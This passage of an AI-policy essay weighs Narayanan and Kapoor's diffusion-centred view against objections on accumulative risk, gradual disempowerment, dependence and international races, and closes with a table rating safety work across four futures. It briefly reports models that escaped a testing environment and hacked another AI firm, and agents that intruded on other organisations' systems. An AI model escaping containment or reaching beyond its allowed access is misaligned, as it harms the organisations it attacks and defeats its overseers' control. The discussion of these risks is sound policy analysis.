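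The fourth group includes open model releases, more competition among developers and several regulators in place of one. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that these measures could make a superintelligent system harder to control. They would pursue the measures cautiously and be ready to change course.

Narayanan and Kapoor oppose nonproliferation, meaning policies that limit who can obtain powerful AI, such as licences to build it or bans on open-weight models. Many organisations already know how to build capable models, costs keep falling, and criminals can ignore licences. Restrictions could also leave a few models running most applications, so that one flaw would affect all of them, much as computer worms in the 2000s exploited the dominance of Microsoft Windows. They add that some restrictions may encourage companies to give AI more power. For example, a chatbot that has to judge whether a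 user is malicious could do so better with access to the user's search history.

Narayanan also advises governments to "promote diffusion, not innovation". They can invest in things that become more valuable as automation increases, such as workers' training, open public data and a reliable electricity grid. They have to adopt AI themselves at a sensible pace. New York City launched a chatbot too early, and it told businesses to break the law, but if agencies wait too long, people will rely on private chatbots for advice about taxes and benefits.

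Narayanan and Kapoor also reject the kind of probability estimates that planning weights depend on. Insurers can estimate the chance of a car accident from past accidents, but nobody has a comparable record of AI catastrophes, and forecasters' estimates often differ by orders of magnitude. They prefer policies that help, or at least do no harm, even if the main assumptions behind them prove wrong. Their objection applies more strongly to estimates of human extinction than to estimates of slow diffusion, because growth forecasters can draw on more than a century of economic data.

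### Objections from those who expect danger before diffusion

AI can do harm without being widely adopted. In July 2026, OpenAI said that its models had escaped a testing environment, reached the internet and hacked another AI firm. The incident was far from a catastrophe, but a more capable system could do much more damage in the same way. This counts against Narayanan and Kapoor's view that AI's risks arise mainly when people deploy it, and that the speed of technical progress therefore matters little.

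Resilience also depends on diffusion, because institutions that are slow to adopt AI will be slow to adopt defences too. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to encourage defenders to adopt AI. In a later essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they say governments have been reluctant to invest in resilience because the US federal government is slow to act and politicians find it easier to justify measures against AI companies than measures across society. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, call resilience the most neglected defence. They have founded a research organisation to study the obstacles to AI's effects on society.

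There is a case for waiting before releasing the most dangerous open models, because a government can lift a restriction that proves unnecessary, while nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded. But the quick arrival of Chinese models with similar abilities supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view that restrictions by one country do not last. Temporary restrictions that give defenders time are consistent with both points.

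oliviahelens, in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, makes a broader objection. She thinks Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right than wrong about the labour market in 2035, but that the more important question is whether AI will change what it means to be human more than any earlier technology.

### Ding and the race between countries

Narayanan and Kapoor support their advice on diffusion with the work of the political scientist Jeffrey Ding. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), Ding argues that a country's economic power depends less on inventing a general purpose technology than on spreading it widely. In the late nineteenth century, German firms led in new industries such as chemicals, but American manufacturers spread machine tools and standardised parts across many industries, partly because the United States trained large numbers of ordinary mechanical engineers.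 In the 1980s, Japan led in consumer electronics and memory chips, but computing spread more widely through the American economy.

A head start on a new AI system can matter little if another country adopts the system faster. Suppose one country gets the system a year before another, a tenth of each economy is ready to use it on arrival, and use then follows the usual S-curve. If use takes 30 years to rise from 10 to 90 percent in the first country and 20 years in the second, the second country takes the lead two years after it gets the system. If the head start is six months, the second country takes the lead one year after it gets the system.

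If Ding is right, a country that delays its most advanced AI development by a few months loses little economically, as long as it keeps spreading the systems it already has. President Trump has rejected calls for a slowdown, arguing that "whoever wins AI, wins". That reasoning is stronger for military power than for economic power. A lead in hacking could matter within months, and if AI speeds up its own development, the leader's advantage could grow. Ding's cases offer little evidence about either possibility.

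Work on international agreements needs to start early. Countries negotiated the Chemical Weapons Convention for more than a decade before signing it in 1993, and it took effect in 1997. Slow diffusion could make an agreement easier, because governments would see less economic reward for racing. But it would not give them more time to agree on how companies train dangerous systems. Governments could agree sooner on smaller steps, such as shared tests or a hotline for reporting incidents.

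Ding's argument supports spreading skills as well as software, but some ways of spreading AI can weaken people's control. A hospital that uses AI to find errors is better protected, while a government that lets AI make its decisions may lose the ability to make them itself.

### Complacency and dependence

After several years without a disaster, governments may cut safety budgets. How much this record should reassure them depends on how likely a danger would have been to produce warnings. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that a hidden danger exists. If it would have a 20 percent chance of causing a visible incident each year, five years without one lower the chance that it exists to 25 percent. If the yearly chance of an incident would be only 2 percent, the chance that the danger exists is still 47 percent. Incident reporting makes quiet years more informative because small failures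 are more likely to become public.

Most Americans are currently concerned about the pace of AI. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) compares five national polls from 2026 in which 55 to 77 percent of adults said AI was moving too fast or should slow down. Hendrix wrote it after AI agents run by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had intruded on other organisations' systems. Concern could fade if such incidents stopped, and even strong concern had not yet produced a federal law.

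Dependence on AI could also grow while diffusion is slow. People stop practising skills when AI does the work for them, and students stop learning skills they expect AI to take over. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) models a person who takes advice from an AI system, comparing what they could have achieved alone at the start with what they achieve while responding to the advice. As the AI's influence over them grows, they can guarantee less for themselves by ignoring it, even if their goals stay the same. The model's baseline stays fixed at the original person, although real people lose unaided skill through disuse.

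Dependence on AI need not be a disaster, since people already rely on electricity and banks. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts disempowerment as permanent only if people lose both meaningful influence and every realistic way to restore it. Organisations can keep a way to restore it by having staff practise working without AI, as hospitals practise for power cuts. These exercises are cheap in the first years of adoption, when many people still have the skills.

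### Accumulative risk and gradual disempowerment

Small harms could also add up. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes decisive risk, such as a sudden takeover by a superintelligent system, from accumulative risk, in which problems such as manipulation, cyberattacks, surveillance and job losses gradually weaken institutions until an ordinary shock causes a collapse.

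Whether this happens depends on how fast societies repair the damage. Suppose a society starts with a resilience of 100, loses 8 points a year to AI-related harms and repairs 5. For 16 years it can absorb a shock of size 50. After 17 years its resilience is 49, and the same shock causes a collapse. If it repairs 8 points a year, its resilience stays at 100. Slow diffusion helps if it slows the damage more than the repair. Narayanan and Kapoor also worry about gradual social harm, but they think it is unlikely to threaten humanity's existence, and they attribute it more to ordinary capitalism than to attackers.

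*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose control without any collapse. It argues that economies and governments serve people partly because they depend on them. In the United States, consumers account for about 70 percent of spending and labour earns about 60 percent of national income. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and soldiers can refuse orders. If AI does this work, companies and governments have less reason to respond to what people want, even if every AI system does what its owner asks.

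Each loss could then cause others. Companies that earn more from AI could spend more on lobbying for favourable laws. People who lose their jobs and live on state support would depend on the state, which would depend less on their taxes. Competition makes the process hard to stop, because a firm or country that keeps people in charge may fall behind those that don't. Kulveit and colleagues think people could grow richer throughout and notice little of this.

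Slow diffusion would delay this process, and some causes of slow diffusion would also weaken it. If bottleneck tasks limit growth, a shrinking share of income goes to tasks that AI does almost for free, and a growing share goes to tasks that still need people. Employers and governments would still depend on workers. But workers could keep their wages and still lose influence over decisions, for example if ministers follow AI advice they cannot check.

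Jedlička's *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) argues that both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit and colleagues describe only feedback that makes the risks worse, and leave out the strikes, protest movements and political conflict through which people have often redirected technology. Kulveit and colleagues do consider resistance, but argue that AI-assisted surveillance and persuasion could weaken it. Jedlička's criticism is still a reason to think a smooth slide into powerlessness is less likely, although the conflict could itself be dangerous.

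Another critic, a reader of Mowshowitz's *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, argued that well-designed AI would solve the problem, because an AI acting as an extension of its user would make that person more powerful. One of Kulveit's co-authors replied that even if everyone had a loyal AI representative, they might still fail to cooperate, as countries do in an arms race. The co-author was uncertain and thought the answer depended on whether cooperation gets easier or harder as everyone becomes more capable. Another reader expected AI to concentrate power in a few people, which would be terrible for everyone else but would still leave humans in control.

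Kulveit and colleagues admit nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to prevent gradual disempowerment. They suggest tracking AI's share of national output and the share of major company decisions that AI makes. They also propose requiring human oversight of critical decisions and taxing AI revenue, but they expect firms and countries to look for ways around such limits. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that people might give up authority over military systems before anyone detects the change, and suggests monitoring the systems over time. Researchers need to start measuring early, because they can only recognise a decline in human control if they know the starting level.

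In the discussion of Mowshowitz's essay, a reader doubted that a small group could fix a problem like gradual disempowerment decades ahead, and compared it to asking a few people in 1990 to prevent the fake news of 2020. A reply conceded that work on gradual disempowerment is much less ready to absorb money than work on AI takeover. A sensible approach is therefore to fund measurement and a few trials of remedies first, then spend more once some remedies work.

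### Kinds of work in the four futures

The table rates how useful each kind of work would be in each of four futures, allowing for the work's lead time. The ratings and lead times are rough judgments. In futures where capability advances slowly, "diffusion" means the spread of weaker systems. Work counts as useful across all four futures if it rates at least medium in each.

Work that fails this test can still deserve funding. If the four futures are equally likely, a project worth 2 units in each averages 2, while a project worth 4 in both futures with fast capability, 1 in one of the others and nothing in the last averages 2.25. The second is the better choice if the funder trusts those probabilities. Security at AI companies resembles the second project. Narayanan and Kapoor would lean towards the first, because they don't trust such probabilities.

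| Kind of work | Lead time | Fast capability, fast diffusion | Fast capability, slow diffusion | Slow capability, fast diffusion | Slow capability, slow diffusion | Holds up in all four? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment research | Unknown, probably years | High | High | Medium | Medium | Yes |
| Security at AI companies | Months to several years | High | High | Medium | Low | No |
| Testing and incident reporting | Weeks to two years | High | High | High | Medium | Yes |
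| Liability and sector rules | Two to ten years | Low | Medium | High | Medium | No |
| Cyber and biological defence | Months to ten years | High | High | Medium | Medium | Yes |
| Labour policy | Several years | High | Medium | High | Low | No |
| International agreements | Several years to over a decade | Medium | High | Medium | Low | No |
| Training new people | Months to five years | Medium | High | Medium | Medium | Yes, if it includes short courses |
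| Protecting human influence | Several years | Medium | Medium | High | Medium | Yes |
| Limits on who may hold AI | Months to years | Medium | Medium | Low | May do harm | No |
| Open release of the strongest models | Almost none | May do harm | May do harm | High | Medium | No |
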